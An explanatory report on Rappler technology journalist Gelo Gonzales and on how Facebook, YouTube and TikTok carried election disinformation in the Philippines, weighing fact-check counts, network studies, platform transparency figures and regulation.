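# Gelo Gonzales on social media platforms, big tech power and election disinformation in the Philippines

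## Gelo Gonzales, Rappler and the place of social media in Philippine politics

Gelo Gonzales is a technology journalist at Rappler, an online news organisation in the Philippines. Gonzales covers phones, games, and the platforms where much of the country's political discussion takes place, including Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. These platforms also carry a good deal of disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread on purpose. Rappler has argued for years that the companies do too little about it, and has urged readers in its technology section not to take the companies' assurances on trust.

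Gonzales read a lot of video game magazines when young and later wrote for one, their first stint in publishing, according to Rappler's *About Gelo Gonzales*. They then spent seven years as a writer and editor at FHM.com.ph, the website of a men's magazine, and its publisher Summit Media, covering cars, basketball, gadgets and video games. They joined Rappler in 2016, and their beat, according to the staff profile, runs from hand-held devices to "the online platforms that have reshaped our lives". Gonzales was still Rappler's tech editor in November 2025. No later source confirms that they still hold the post, and the profile gives no start date for it.

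Gonzales's career is better documented than their articles. Stored copies of Rappler's technology pieces often lack the byline, and Gonzales's authorship of any particular article on platforms, elections or fact-checking could not be confirmed. Gonzales very probably wrote such articles, given how Rappler describes the beat.

Subject and tone aren't enough to identify Gonzales's articles, because much of the newsroom was writing about the same things. Before the 2022 election, Rappler published a reading list of its work on disinformation that gave headlines but no bylines. One piece covered false information on Messenger, Facebook's chat service, another covered political lies on YouTube showbiz channels, and a third covered celebrities and influencers who took money to boost government propaganda. "YouTube's unclear policies allow lies to thrive" could as easily be the work of an investigative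 reporter as of a technology editor.

The technology section's output at least shows what kind of desk Gonzales works on. Its round-up of 2022, which has no byline in the stored copy, covers Apple's forced move to USB-C chargers, the retirement of Internet Explorer, and Facebook's first fall in daily users, after which the company lost nearly $240 billion in stock market value. It also covers the European Union's new law on platforms and Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, including the layoffs that reached the content moderation team. Two other pieces from the section bear more directly on elections: a count of false claims, compiled by Rappler before the 2022 vote, and a long feature on TikTok, published that December. Neither has a known byline, so this report credits both to Rappler as a whole.

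### A country on Facebook

Facebook first became established in the Philippines because it was cheap to use. According to EngageMedia, a digital rights group, the company began subsidising access to its mobile app there in 2013 to gain users, and phone companies sold cheap data plans that often included access. Someone whose plan covers only Facebook can read a headline for free but has to pay to open the article and check whether the headline is true.

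Estimates of how many Filipinos use Facebook vary, partly because they measure different things. The Post's *Meta is done with fact-checking*, citing the data company Statista, put the number at 87.4 million in January 2023, or nearly 74% of the population. The Government of Canada's *From 'likes' to leaders* gives an older figure of nearly 97%, but only of Filipinos who are online. National Geographic's *In this country, social media is successfully rewriting an autocratic past* reports that, according to Facebook's own data, everyone over 13 in the country has an account, but it cautions about false accounts.

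National Geographic gives the number of registered voters as 67 million, some 20 million fewer than Statista's count of Facebook users. Teenagers too young to vote explain part of that gap. Fake profiles run by people like "Jon", whom a reporter interviewed for BBC's *Philippines election* just before the 2022 vote, may explain another part. Jon, who called himself a troll or, politically speaking, a "social media marketing consultant", said he worked most days from ten in the morning until three at night running hundreds of Facebook pages and fake profiles. He said his clients included governors, congressmen and mayors. One man's description of his work can't establish how large the trade is, but it does show why the number of Facebook accounts is a poor measure of the number of people using it, and why a post's popularity there is weak evidence of what Filipinos think.

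Even by the lowest of these figures, a politician can reach most Filipino voters through one company's app. Filipinos spend an average of 11 hours a day online, according to National Geographic, and many of them use Facebook to get news, shop and message family.

### From Duterte to Marcos

In January 2016 Rappler invited five presidential candidates to a forum at De La Salle University in Manila, and only Rodrigo Duterte came. Bloomberg Businessweek's *What Happens When the Government Uses Facebook as a Weapon?* (2017) opens with him walking down the aisle past nearly 2,000 students with their phones out, while Maria Ressa, Rappler's co-founder, waits at the front to introduce him. Unlike Duterte, the other four evidently thought they could skip an online news site's event.

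Duterte won that year, and the BBC reports that critics say a wave of false news carried him to victory, though there is no way to test what would have happened without Facebook. Internews, an American non-profit that supports independent media, takes a similar view in *The Evolution of Disinformation in Three Electoral Cycles* (2023), which covers 2016 under the heading "angry populism turbocharged by social media". Its theme for the 2019 midterm elections is influencer culture, and for 2022 it is "parallel public spheres", meaning groups of voters who draw on rival sources of information and so disagree about what has happened as well as about whom to support.

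The aftermath of the 2016 election is better documented than the causes of its result. Duterte's government waged a "war on drugs" that killed large numbers of people, and its online supporters harassed those who objected. The Canadian government's study calls this "patriotic trolling", meaning state-sponsored harassment campaigns intended to frighten individuals into silence. By the time of that study, Rappler's journalists and data scientists had built a database of more than 11 million personal profiles while tracking the sites, accounts and groups that steadily spread disinformation. A profile's inclusion in the database doesn't mean its owner is a propagandist.

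Rappler then turned to the Marcos family. Ferdinand Marcos Sr. had ruled as a dictator until a popular revolt removed him in 1986. His son, Ferdinand "Bongbong" Marcos Jr., ran for vice president in 2016 and lost. In 2019 Rappler published a three-part study of "networked propaganda", which followed the rise and spread of pro-Marcos pages and channels on Facebook and YouTube. MDIF, a fund that invests in independent media, reports in *Fighting disinformation during the Philippine elections* that Rappler used Sharktank, a tool it had built to monitor public posts, for its Facebook investigations that year. The study's argument depends on the propaganda being networked, because a single page praising the old regime is somebody's opinion, while many pages pushing the same stories at the same time start to look like a campaign. Outsiders rarely see enough to be sure whether such activity is organised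 or just ordinary enthusiasm.

The series came out more than two years before the May 2022 presidential election, so Rappler can't have invented the theory to explain a result it disliked.

Marcos Jr. ran in that election on national unity and a glowing picture of his father's rule, with Duterte's daughter Sara as his running mate. His rivals included Leni Robredo, then the vice president, and Manny Pacquiao, the boxer turned senator. Earlier candidates had competed in televised debates and spent most of their money on television, radio and print, but EngageMedia found that this campaign moved decisively online. Marcos led every pre-election survey by a wide margin. He won almost 59% of the vote, making him the first president to win a majority under the 1987 constitution.

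A lead that steady makes it hard to believe that any one batch of false posts in the final weeks decided the result. The critics' case is more plausible if the influence was gradual. More than a third of registered voters were born after the elder Marcos lost power, according to National Geographic, so they knew the period from school, relatives and what they saw on their phones. Years of flattering accounts of his rule could have influenced them long before they voted. EngageMedia makes the more modest claim that the online environment contributed to the success of Marcos revisionism, which is easier to defend than saying it won the election.

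The Marcos and Duterte camps have since fallen out, and some of their online followers have changed sides. The Reuters Institute noted in 2025 that Maharlika, a political vlogger in the United States who had strongly supported Marcos, was now among the president's loudest critics. Duterte's arrest in March 2025 set off a new run of false posts on Facebook, and the drug war killings are now before the International Criminal Court. Du (2026), in *Social media, number of killings make Duterte ICC trial unique*, reports that Ross Tugade, an assistant to counsel at the court, counts social media among the things that set the trial apart.

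### Critic and contractor

Rappler started on Facebook, a company it criticises. Ressa said in PBS Frontline's *Maria Ressa* in 2018 that she had spent almost 20 years running CNN's bureaus in Manila and then Jakarta before going home to build something. Rappler's founders launched a Facebook page called Move.PH in 2011, and the news site followed in 2012. Its aim, according to Rappler's *Power Journalism That Makes a Difference*, was to combine journalism and technology to strengthen Philippine democracy.

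The writer of a first-person Rappler column, evidently Ressa, says she is "among Facebook's worst critics" but grants that Rappler could not have grown as it did without Facebook. She also defends working with the company as one of its three fact-checking partners in the country, concluding, "I don't think we have a choice." She argues that the technology is too powerful to leave alone and that partners can push Facebook to understand its effects.

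Meta, Facebook's parent company, pays outside organisations to rate the accuracy of posts under its third-party fact-checking program. GMA Network, a Philippine broadcaster, lists the local partners as Agence France-Presse, Rappler and VERA Files. The Oversight Board (2026), a body Meta set up to review its content decisions, still described Rappler as one of Meta's fact-checkers in the Philippines in a ruling on a manipulated video about Duterte.

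This gives Rappler's reporters knowledge that most technology journalists lack. Their colleagues routinely handle false posts, see the same story come back under new names, and learn how Meta responds to complaints. As early as 2020, Rappler and human rights groups had told Meta how the Duterte-Marcos alliance used Facebook for red-tagging, or publicly branding critics as communists or terrorists. Internews' *Red Tagging in the Philippines* (2023) recounts this and concludes that Meta did little beyond acknowledging that its service was "associated with a range of salient human rights risks". Internews isn't neutral, since it had worked with Rappler on a study of Philippine disinformation the year before, but the acknowledgement is Meta's own, from an assessment of its effect on human rights.

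The same position gives Rappler several interests, some of which conflict. As a contractor, it has a reason to go easy on its client, though there is little sign that it has done so. It also has a reason to defend the program that pays it, which is relevant when Rappler explains why fact-checking matters. Rappler also has an interest in how readers reach its site, whether directly, through search or through social media. It told GIJN, the Global Investigative Journalism Network, that it saw "no future for digital news unless we build our own tech", and in late 2023 it launched its own Communities app. A reader who comes to distrust Facebook is therefore, to a modest extent, a potential user of Rappler's product. Rappler was itself a target, and it and Ressa fought court cases that arose under Duterte after critical reporting on the drug war.

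This doesn't make the reporting wrong, but it affects how far readers can rely on different parts of it. Other people can check Rappler's claims that a video is fake or that a page posted something on a particular day. Its views on what the companies intend, or what governments should do to them, warrant more caution because Rappler has a stake in the answer.

They also come from different people, whom outsiders tend to conflate. Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, is the campaigner. The International Press Institute reported that she called for urgent regulation of big tech at a congress in New York in September 2022. When Meta ended its American fact-checking program in January 2025, she warned of "extremely dangerous times ahead", as quoted in The Star's *Nobel winner Ressa tells AFP 'dangerous times' ahead* (2025). The 2022 TikTok feature names her as one of several people it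 quotes, which suggests that its writer, whose identity is uncertain, did not regard her opinions as the article's own.

Gemma Mendoza worked at the Philippine Senate before turning to journalism, joined the investigative magazine Newsbreak in 2001, and helped set up Move.PH. She now leads Rappler's work on disinformation, which Rappler's *About Gemma B. Mendoza* describes as a mix of big data research, fact-checking and community workshops. Studies of propaganda networks are therefore part of her work rather than the technology desk's. *Patient Zero* (2022), a joint study by Rappler and Internews, is one example. It traced how messages about the drug war, the press and martial law spread from account to account, and argued that platforms collect and use so much data on people's behaviour that they have become potent tools for changing it.

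That last argument also appears in the technology section's TikTok feature, so the two sides of Rappler plainly share ideas. But shared ideas don't show who wrote what, and neither Ressa's speeches nor Mendoza's research can replace Gonzales's missing bylines.

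## The case against recommendation algorithms and company promises

Rappler's fullest criticism of social media feeds is a December 2022 feature on TikTok by an unknown author. Rappler explains why TikTok kept growing in a year when Facebook and YouTube lost revenue, and gives the same reasons for why it is dangerous.

Facebook originally filled each user's feed with posts from people they had agreed to connect with. An older Rappler piece included the complaint that Facebook's feed pushes people into "social bubbles that don't talk to each other". TikTok's main feed, the For You page, takes no account of who knows whom. Its recommendation algorithm, the software that chooses what each user sees next, can pick from anyone's videos on the platform. It shows a video the user might enjoy, measures the response and adjusts the next choice. Maria Elize Mendoza writes in *Dance, Duet, and Disinformation*,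 an essay on a University of the Philippines site, that users who like or comment on a video are shown more of the same kind, and that users with few followers can still reach a wide audience.

Rappler's most striking example is a manipulated video from May 2022 in which a priest seems to scold Leni Robredo and her running mate, Kiko Pangilinan, for forcing him to wear a pink mask. The video drew more than 7 million views, but the view count doesn't show how many came from the For You page and how many from people sharing the link.

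TikTok's rivals copied the design. Facebook began recommending more posts from outside users' networks in June 2022, Instagram launched Reels and YouTube launched Shorts. In Alphabet's *Neal Mohan, Chief Executive Officer of YouTube* (2025), Mohan said engaged views on Shorts had grown about 20% in a year. Rappler's criticism of TikTok's feed therefore applies to much of what Filipinos now watch elsewhere.

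Rappler also argues that video is harder to check than text. Automated tools can scan text more easily than speech and pictures, and TikTok's editing tools let anyone remix and repost a clip. Mendoza describes a video that pairs footage of Ferdinand Marcos Sr. giving a speech with fake audio of him predicting the country's future. Software that read only the caption could easily miss the fake. Live video is even harder to check. The Conversation's *TikTok is propagandists’ new tool to win elections in Southeast Asia* points out that no company could afford enough staff to watch it all.

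The feature completes its case with the argument about behavioural data that Rappler and Internews had already made in *Patient Zero*. It calls a business that profits from such data "surveillance capitalism". Rappler says TikTok's data collection leaves users "potentially vulnerable to micro-targeting and manipulation", but gives no case of a Philippine campaign using TikTok's data that way. A propagandist hardly needs to, since anyone can upload a video for free and let the software find the audience.

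### YouTube's 70%

The argument about YouTube is older and relies on one figure. Robbin Dagle and Rossine Fallorina, two researchers who wrote in Rappler about YouTube "news" channels in the 2019 midterms, argued that YouTube sells more advertising the longer people watch, so it gains from recommendations that keep them watching, including extreme ones. They cited a statement that Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, made at a trade show in January 2018. Tubefilter's *YouTube Says 70% Of All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own* (2018) reported that 70% of all watch time came from recommendations, while CBS News' *CES* (2018) gave the figure as "more than 75 percent".

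Either way, it is an old company figure, the kind Rappler tells readers not to take on trust. It also covers everything on YouTube, so it doesn't separate recommended lies from harmless videos such as cartoons.

EU DisinfoLab (2021), a European group that studies disinformation, published better evidence with reporting from Rappler. They followed a video claiming that "Marcos gold can save the world", part of a popular myth that the Marcos family owns a million tons of gold. The video had 1,036,773 views when Rappler fact-checked it in February 2019 and about 1.9 million a year later. In January 2019, YouTube had begun recommending fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules, starting in the United States. When Rappler asked two years later, YouTube gave no date for the change in the Philippines and didn't say whether the gold video broke any rule.

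### What the outside tests found

Rappler's claim that up to 20% of TikTok's search results contain false information comes from *Beware the 'New Google'* (Brewster, Arvanitis and colleagues, 2022), a study by NewsGuard, an American company that tracks misinformation. Four analysts in the United States ran 27 searches, opening a new account for each one so that past viewing couldn't affect the results. They judged the first 20 videos from each search, 540 in all, and found false or misleading claims in 105 (19.4%). Google's results contained far less misinformation.

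Many of the search terms weren't neutral, although Rappler described them that way. They included "Bucha fake", about a massacre in Ukraine, and "Uvalde tx conspiracy", about a school shooting in Texas. The wording made a large difference in the ten searches on American elections and the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. Five used plain terms such as "2022 election" and "January 6", and they returned six false videos out of 100. The other five, which included "January 6 FBI" and "Was the 2020 election stolen?", returned 27 out of 100.

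TikTok still bears some responsibility, because its own search bar suggested many of the loaded phrases. When an analyst typed "climate change", it suggested "climate change debunked". But the 20% figure is a poor guide to what people find when they search for an election in ordinary words.

The figure is also for search, while most of Rappler's argument is about the feed. An earlier NewsGuard test, from March 2022, is more relevant. Mellor (2022) reports in *TikTok slammed for videos sharing false information about Russia’s war on Ukraine* that TikTok put false videos about the war on the For You pages of new accounts within minutes. Neither test dealt with Philippine politics.

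Kenya is in some ways a better comparison, since it too was heading for a tense election in 2022 with a young TikTok audience. *From Dance App to Political Mercenary* (Madung, 2022), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on internet issues, examined 132 videos from 33 accounts. The videos had more than 4 million views in total. One, with over 505,000 views, showed a doctored image of a candidate in a bloodstained shirt holding a knife to his own neck.

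Madung found the videos by searching for candidates, parties, places and ethnic communities, and picked out the problematic ones. The sample therefore can't show what share of Kenyan political videos on TikTok was false. Madung also had no data on what appeared in people's feeds. Many of the videos had far more views than their accounts had followers, and Madung inferred from this that the algorithm had helped spread them. The inference is reasonable, but heavy sharing on other apps would produce the same pattern.

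The study's interviews with former moderators may be its most useful part for a Philippine reader. Gadear Ayed described reviewing 1,000 videos a day, some of them in Hebrew, which Ayed doesn't know. If TikTok staffed its Philippine moderation in the same way, lies about martial law told in Tagalog would have had a good chance of getting through, but the interviews don't show that any did. According to Mozilla's *Disinformation on TikTok gaslights political tensions ahead of Kenya’s 2022 elections* (2022), TikTok took down several of the videos and accounts after seeing the research. Mozilla's follow-up after the vote, *Platforms failed to curb misinformation after Kenyan election*, found false posts going viral without labels on Facebook and Twitter, so the failure wasn't limited to TikTok.

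TikTok bans political advertising, but Rappler's third outside source, Mozilla's *Th€se Are Not Po£itical Ad$* (2021), argued that the ban was easy to evade because a political group could pay an influencer instead of buying an advertisement. The Technology 202 (2021), a newsletter on technology policy, described the evidence as more than a dozen American influencers, both conservative and liberal, who had "apparent financial ties" to political organisations and made no basic disclosure. Rappler repeated Mozilla's firmer wording, that the influencers "had undisclosed paid relationships". A dozen or so cases are enough to show that the loophole existed, but they give little indication of how widely it was used.

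The campaign group Global Witness later ran a stronger test. In September 2024 it submitted ads containing election falsehoods to TikTok, Facebook and YouTube. It had written the ads to break all three companies' rules, so it knew that each company should reject all of them. Researchers who search for videos already online can't know how many a company should have rejected. Tech Brief reported that TikTok was still failing to enforce its ban consistently.

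I think that is good evidence of weak enforcement, but none of these tests can measure how many people believed what they saw. A December 2021 Internews study of Philippine TikTok, quoted in Asia News Network's *Philippines ‘TruthTokers’ count on public pushback*, found large engagement with false videos, but their reach was hard to determine. The columnist Tim Culpan conceded in June 2022 that "we may never know" how much TikTok helped Marcos win.

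Experiments can test cause and effect more directly, but their results differ. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for ten days in 2024. Showing people fewer hostile partisan posts improved their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and showing them more worsened those feelings by a similar amount.

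The second result strengthens Rappler's case because it shows that ranking alone can change how people feel about their opponents. It doesn't show that ranking makes people believe false history, and neither experiment took place in the Philippines or on TikTok.

People can also manipulate the feed deliberately. VERA Files' *The TikTok campaign to rebrand ‘POGO Mayor’ Alice Guo* identified 45 TikTok accounts that showed signs of coordination between May and December 2024. They promoted Guo, a mayor under investigation over alleged links to illegal offshore gambling firms, as a progressive leader. Changing the algorithm might have reduced the audience for those videos, but it would not have stopped people from making them.

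### What the removal figures leave out

TikTok answers its critics partly with figures on the videos it removes. According to its transparency report for the second half of 2020, which Rappler cites, TikTok removed 89.1 million videos, less than 1% of all uploads. It removed 92.4% of them before any user reported them, 83.3% before anyone had watched them, and 93.5% within a day of posting.

Those percentages cover only the videos that TikTok caught, so a company could report excellent percentages while missing most of the false videos on its platform. By TikTok's own figures, nearly 15 million of the removed videos had at least one view before they were taken down. And "less than 1%" can be a lot on a site this size. EU DisinfoLab made the same point about YouTube, where users were uploading more than 500 hours of video a minute in 2019, so 1% would be five hours of harmful video every minute.

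The total is also a poor measure of disinformation. NewsGuard's analysts noted that TikTok removed more than 102 million videos in the first quarter of 2022, less than 1% of them under its "integrity and authenticity" rules, the category that includes harmful misinformation. Rappler would have done better to use this figure, since the one it chose was almost two years old by December 2022.

Rappler quoted an American media reform group, which had complained in October 2022 that Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and TikTok didn't publish enough data to reveal gaps in their enforcement. The group advised technology reporters to "take nothing from the platforms at face value". That is sound advice, but missing data can't prove that enforcement is bad either.

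TikTok Philippines told Rappler that it was "very keen on combating misinformation" and said its approach was to remove false content, promote authoritative sources and teach digital literacy. It had worked with the election commission on a voter guide, and it had partners, including Agence France-Presse and Internews, to help identify false claims and coordinated accounts. It also pointed to classes for 20 video creators, run with the United Nations Development Program. Such projects have continued, including one for teenagers and their families that Reyes (2026) reported on in August 2026 in *TikTok launches #ThinkTwice Family Guide*. The companies can easily count guides and classes, but those counts don't show whether fewer people believe false videos.

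Toff Rada, TikTok's head of public policy in the Philippines, gave a more direct answer after the May 2022 election, denying that TikTok was a "primary driver" of political disinformation (Mateo, *TikTok defends platform amid concerns over political disinformation*). Rada said that positive, authentic videos did best, that few candidates even had accounts, and that young people didn't necessarily come to TikTok for politics, but admitted that the system wasn't perfect.

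The point about candidates' accounts is weak because, as Mendoza observes, the videos usually came from ordinary supporters, whose amateur style made them more convincing than official ones. Rada's claim about positive videos may well be true, but it is also a weak defense of TikTok, because a cheerful video about a golden age under Marcos Sr. is still false.

### Chinese ownership

ByteDance, a Chinese company, owns TikTok, and Chinese law can compel companies to hand over data. TikTok Philippines told Rappler that it would refuse such a request and that it stores Filipino users' data in the United States and Singapore. When TikTok made the same defence in Australia, Fergus Ryan, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, replied that the location doesn't matter if staff in China can access the data. BuzzFeed had reported in June 2022 on leaked recordings in which TikTok employees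 said that colleagues in China could access American users' data.

Another worry is that Beijing could make TikTok's feed favour some political views. Rappler quotes an American senator on that possibility but offers no evidence that it has happened in the Philippines. The US Congress passed a law in 2024 requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban. In January 2026 ByteDance moved the American business into a joint venture, keeping just under 20%, but that deal doesn't cover Filipino users.

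### The Digital Services Act

Rappler ended its feature with the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lets regulators fine a platform up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue. The maximum fine for TikTok, which Rappler expected to earn about $10 billion in 2022, would be about $600 million. Rappler presented the fines as a penalty for failing to police illegal content, but most political falsehoods are legal. The law's more relevant provisions require the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections, undergo independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data. With that data, researchers could begin to answer the questions about reach that NewsGuard and Madung couldn't.

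Enforcement has been slow. The European Commission issued its first fine under the law in December 2025, when it ordered X to pay €120 million for misleading users with its blue check marks, keeping a poor archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to public data. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive, citing endless scrolling, autoplay and personalised recommendations. TikTok rejected the finding. The Commission was concerned with users' wellbeing rather than false claims, but the features it named are largely the ones Rappler described in 2022.

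None of this binds the companies in the Philippines. In June, Chua (2026) reported in *More moves to regulate online disinformation* that Philippine lawmakers were proposing new penalties of their own. Unless a law also gives outsiders access to the platforms' data, Filipino researchers will still have to rely on searches, public view counts and whatever the companies choose to publish.

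## What counts and network studies showed about the 2022 election

Filipino researchers had no access to the platforms' own data, so they counted what they could see. Rappler's TikTok feature uses one such count, of 207 fact-checked claims on Facebook, 24 on YouTube and 20 on TikTok from October 2021 to March 2022. The numbers come from Rappler's *Fake News, Internet Propaganda, and Philippine elections* (2022), which drew on 256 claims that Rappler had checked. The study, co-written by political consultant and lecturer Gerardo Eusebio, was presented to #FactsFirstPH, a coalition of more than 100 Philippine groups formed to counter false claims before the vote.

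Samson (2022) reports in *As video is king, misinformation takes its throne in TikTok era* that VERA Files flagged 298 pieces of social media content, 207 of them on Facebook. TikTok came second and YouTube third.

The matching figures of 207 probably don't come from confusing the two studies, because they counted different things. Eusebio's study counted claims over six months, including some about medicine and the war in Ukraine. VERA Files counted individual posts about the election only, from 1 October 2021 to 30 November 2022, according to its *Filipinos face rapid fire falsehoods on social media in 2022 elections* (2022). An error in Eusebio's study is more likely, because 207 is also its number of outright falsehoods, although its three platform figures add up to 251, which fits within its total of 256.

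The disagreement over second place doesn't mean much either. YouTube led TikTok by only four claims in the first count, which stopped in March and so missed April, VERA Files' busiest month. Tsek.ph, a collaborative fact-checking project led by the University of the Philippines, also put YouTube ahead of TikTok, but VERA Files is a member of Tsek.ph, so their counts overlap.

### Dividing by users

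Facebook has far more users than TikTok, so a fairer comparison might divide the number of claims on each platform by the size of its audience. Samson puts Facebook's Philippine users at 83.85 million in early 2022, and Rappler puts TikTok's at 35.96 million adults. Justin Muyot, a policy consultant writing for Rappler, cites YouTube's own figure of 45 million adult viewers.

| Platform | Claims, Oct 2021 to Mar 2022 | Users | Claims per million users |
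|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 207 | 83.85 million | 2.47 |
| YouTube | 24 | 45 million adults | 0.53 |
| TikTok | 20 | 35.96 million adults | 0.56 |

Facebook's lead over TikTok falls from about ten to one to a little over four to one, and TikTok moves slightly ahead of YouTube. But the user figures aren't directly comparable. Facebook's equals 78.6% of the entire population, so it is unlikely to cover only adults, while the other two exclude everyone under 18. About 27% of TikTok's users worldwide were aged 13 to 17, according to Rappler. If the same were true in the Philippines, TikTok would have had about 49 million users and a rate of 0.41, which would put it back below YouTube, though YouTube's rate would also fall if its teenage users were counted.

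Even with better user figures, the comparison would still be unreliable, because it includes only the claims that fact-checkers chose to check. Meta paid both Rappler and VERA Files to check posts on its platforms, which gave them a reason to look there first. Nobody knows how many false videos they would have found on TikTok with the same effort.

It's also hard to attribute a falsehood to a single platform. In March 2022 someone spliced a priest's homily with clips of Marcos rallies, so that the priest seemed to endorse him. Samson reports that the video got 311,000 views on TikTok. A Facebook page posted it the same day and drew 4.89 million interactions. Six more Facebook pages, five Facebook accounts and two YouTube channels then added a combined 4.84 million.

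The counts are more useful for showing whom the falsehoods helped. VERA Files found 84 pieces of content that flattered Marcos and published 82 fact-checks of attacks on Robredo. In Eusebio's study, nearly all the claims about Robredo were hostile, and nearly all those about Marcos made him look better. Rappler (2022) reported the same pattern in Tsek.ph's first 200 or so fact-checks of that year. The fact-checkers also checked claims that favoured Robredo, including one that the Tokyo Skytree had turned pink in her honour, but far fewer of them. A Marcos supporter could reply that the fact-checkers had picked these claims too.

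### Mentions, engagement and clusters

Rappler and Nerve, a data consultancy in Manila, scanned public posts about the candidates in February and March 2022. They found 12,000 mentions of Marcos on TikTok and 11,167 of Robredo, a lead of about 7%. A mention could be praise or abuse, so the lead is weak evidence of who was more popular.

The gap in engagement was wider. Rappler reports that Marcos led in average views, likes, comments, downloads and shares per video, with Robredo and Pacquiao virtually tied for second. Among the videos with the most shares and plays, 46% mentioned Marcos and 26% mentioned Robredo. Most of the top videos about the Marcoses showed a likeable, good-looking family with an enviable life, according to a Philippine Daily Inquirer investigation cited by Rappler, and fact-checkers can't do much with such videos.

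The analysts sorted Facebook pages and groups by the sources they shared. Supporters made up 71% of Marcos's network, and accounts hostile to him made up less than 3%. Robredo had slightly more mentions overall, and her network drew on a wider range of sources, including news organisations and fact-checkers. She was well ahead on Twitter, where the analytics firm Graphika found that the pro-Robredo cluster was bigger than the pro-Marcos and pro-Duterte clusters combined. But Twitter had only 10.5 million Philippine users, and Rappler warned that social media trends did not reliably predict how people would vote.

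Gemma Mendoza later presented a larger analysis of more than two million posts from Facebook, Twitter and TikTok. Its main finding, according to Rappler, was that the posts' underlying message attacked the press. This matters because people who have learned to distrust Rappler won't be persuaded by its fact-checks. A separate study published by Rappler started from 2,162,463 Facebook posts and argued that supposedly non-political pages had carried election propaganda to people who weren't looking for politics.

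### YouTube's "news" channels

The most detailed evidence about recommendations comes from Rappler's *The rise of Meta-partisan ‘news’ ecosystems on YouTube* (2022), by Fatima Gaw, Ira Cruz and Luisa Pineda of the University of the Philippines. They collected more than 20,000 election videos from May 2021 to February 2022 and looked for channels that used words such as "news" or its Filipino equivalent, "balita". After removing mainstream outlets, they were left with 124 of 3,453 channels.

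They then mapped which channels YouTube's system treated as related. The 124 channels made up 4% of the network but were densely connected to one another, so YouTube was likely to recommend them together. Most were in the same community as Marcos's official channel, the state broadcaster PTV and SMNI, a media network owned by the preacher Apollo Quiboloy, a friend of Duterte.

The researchers also closely studied 24 of the channels' top videos. One channel, Duterte News Report, took a CNN Philippines newscast and put the label "news.ph" over it. Another labelled an edited compilation "Live News". Several used SMNI footage as evidence and praised SMNI as unbiased.

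This goes further than the fact-check counts because it shows how YouTube's system linked the channels. But a map of likely recommendations doesn't record who clicked on them. At a briefing in April 2022, Gaw said the channels had produced 500 videos in ten months and assumed 50,000 views for each (Rappler, 2022). That would make 25 million views, but the 50,000 was a guess.

### What the work paid

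More than a dozen pro-Marcos vloggers spoke to Rappler reporter Rambo Talabong for a documentary, and all of them said money was their main incentive. *Rappler documentary reveals YouTube role in pro-Marcos vloggers’ disinformation drive*, a review by the Philippine press freedom group CMFR, gives the sums they mentioned. A channel with 10,000 subscribers could earn up to 25,000 pesos a month (about $450), and one with 100,000 could earn up to 400,000 pesos (about $7,300). One vlogger was grateful to be at home with his family instead of working in Singapore.

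The vloggers reported these figures themselves, and "up to" gives only the maximum, so they may usually have earned much less. CMFR says the money came from YouTube rather than from Marcos's campaign. If so, the campaign didn't need to hire them, because YouTube was already paying them to make videos that Marcos supporters wanted to watch.

Other influencers probably were paid for political work. In *Political Economy of Covert Influence Operations in the 2022 Philippine Elections*, Gaw, Bunquin and colleagues (2023) scored accounts on 18 signs of covert campaigning, drawn from their networks, behaviour and content. They found 1,425 accounts with several of those signs, and estimated that political spending on such influencers in the presidential and vice-presidential races was between 600 million and 1.5 billion pesos ($10.9 million to $27 million). The lower figure assumes that some influencers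 were on retainer, and the higher one assumes that clients paid by the post. The deals had no written contracts, so the researchers inferred the payments from the accounts' public behaviour.

Their ranking of platforms is almost the reverse of the fact-checkers'. YouTube had 587 of the accounts, TikTok 544, Facebook 207 (unrelated to any earlier 207) and Twitter 87. Paid influencers and false claims are different things, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the fact-check counts that YouTube and TikTok played only a minor role.

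### Why takedowns and advertising rules failed

*Operating the Propaganda Machine*, a 2023 study by the digital rights group DigitalReach, tried to explain why the companies' policies had made so little difference. Chi summarises its argument in *Social media giants' 'fake news' policies failed to prevent disinformation*. When a platform removed a video, another account could repost it, or the same account could post it on another platform, and fact-checkers had to debunk it again. Much of the propaganda also broke no rules. A video showing Marcos as a loving family man, for example, makes no false claim, and deleting it would be hard to reconcile with free speech.

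Most of the activity also fell outside advertising rules. TikTok, Twitter and YouTube banned political ads, but people who weren't candidates could still upload campaign material as ordinary posts. Facebook allowed political ads if the buyer declared who was behind them. According to the Influence Industry Project's *Influence Campaigns in the Philippines*, Robredo spent more on Facebook ads than anyone else in 2022, while Marcos registered no spending. Facebook's ad records alone would have made Robredo's online campaign look like the bigger one.

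Gaw thought YouTube's ban was counterproductive because it closed a legitimate route for campaigning and pushed everyone into covert campaigning. That seems too strong, since Facebook kept the legitimate route open and still had plenty of covert campaigning. Her other complaint, that YouTube "didn't do anything" about a list she had given it of channels that distorted history, is harder to dismiss.

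### From exposure to votes

DigitalReach concluded that Marcos very likely would not have won without his "weaponization of social media". Gemma Mendoza told a briefing in July 2022 that disinformation was a key factor in the outcome, according to Rappler (2022). Maria Elize Mendoza (2022), in *Philippine Elections 2022*, asks how TikTok helped "swing" the election, and notes that Marcos had led every survey by a wide margin.

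Marcos won 31.6 million votes. If nearly five million of those voters had chosen someone else, his share would have fallen to half of the total, but he would almost certainly still have won because nine rivals were splitting the rest.

None of the studies measured a shift close to that size. Eusebio's study estimated that as many as 22.49 million people had been exposed to false claims. It reached that figure by dividing a total of 67.48 million likes, shares, views and comments by three, so someone who liked, shared and commented on forty posts would count as forty people. The two claims with the most interactions were about the war in Ukraine.

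A different problem with the network maps is that they don't distinguish people who followed Marcos pages because they already admired the family from people whom those pages converted. Jon Benedik Bunquin, who worked on the influencer study and a large mapping of election posts, cautioned that such research is "not a dipstick of public opinion".

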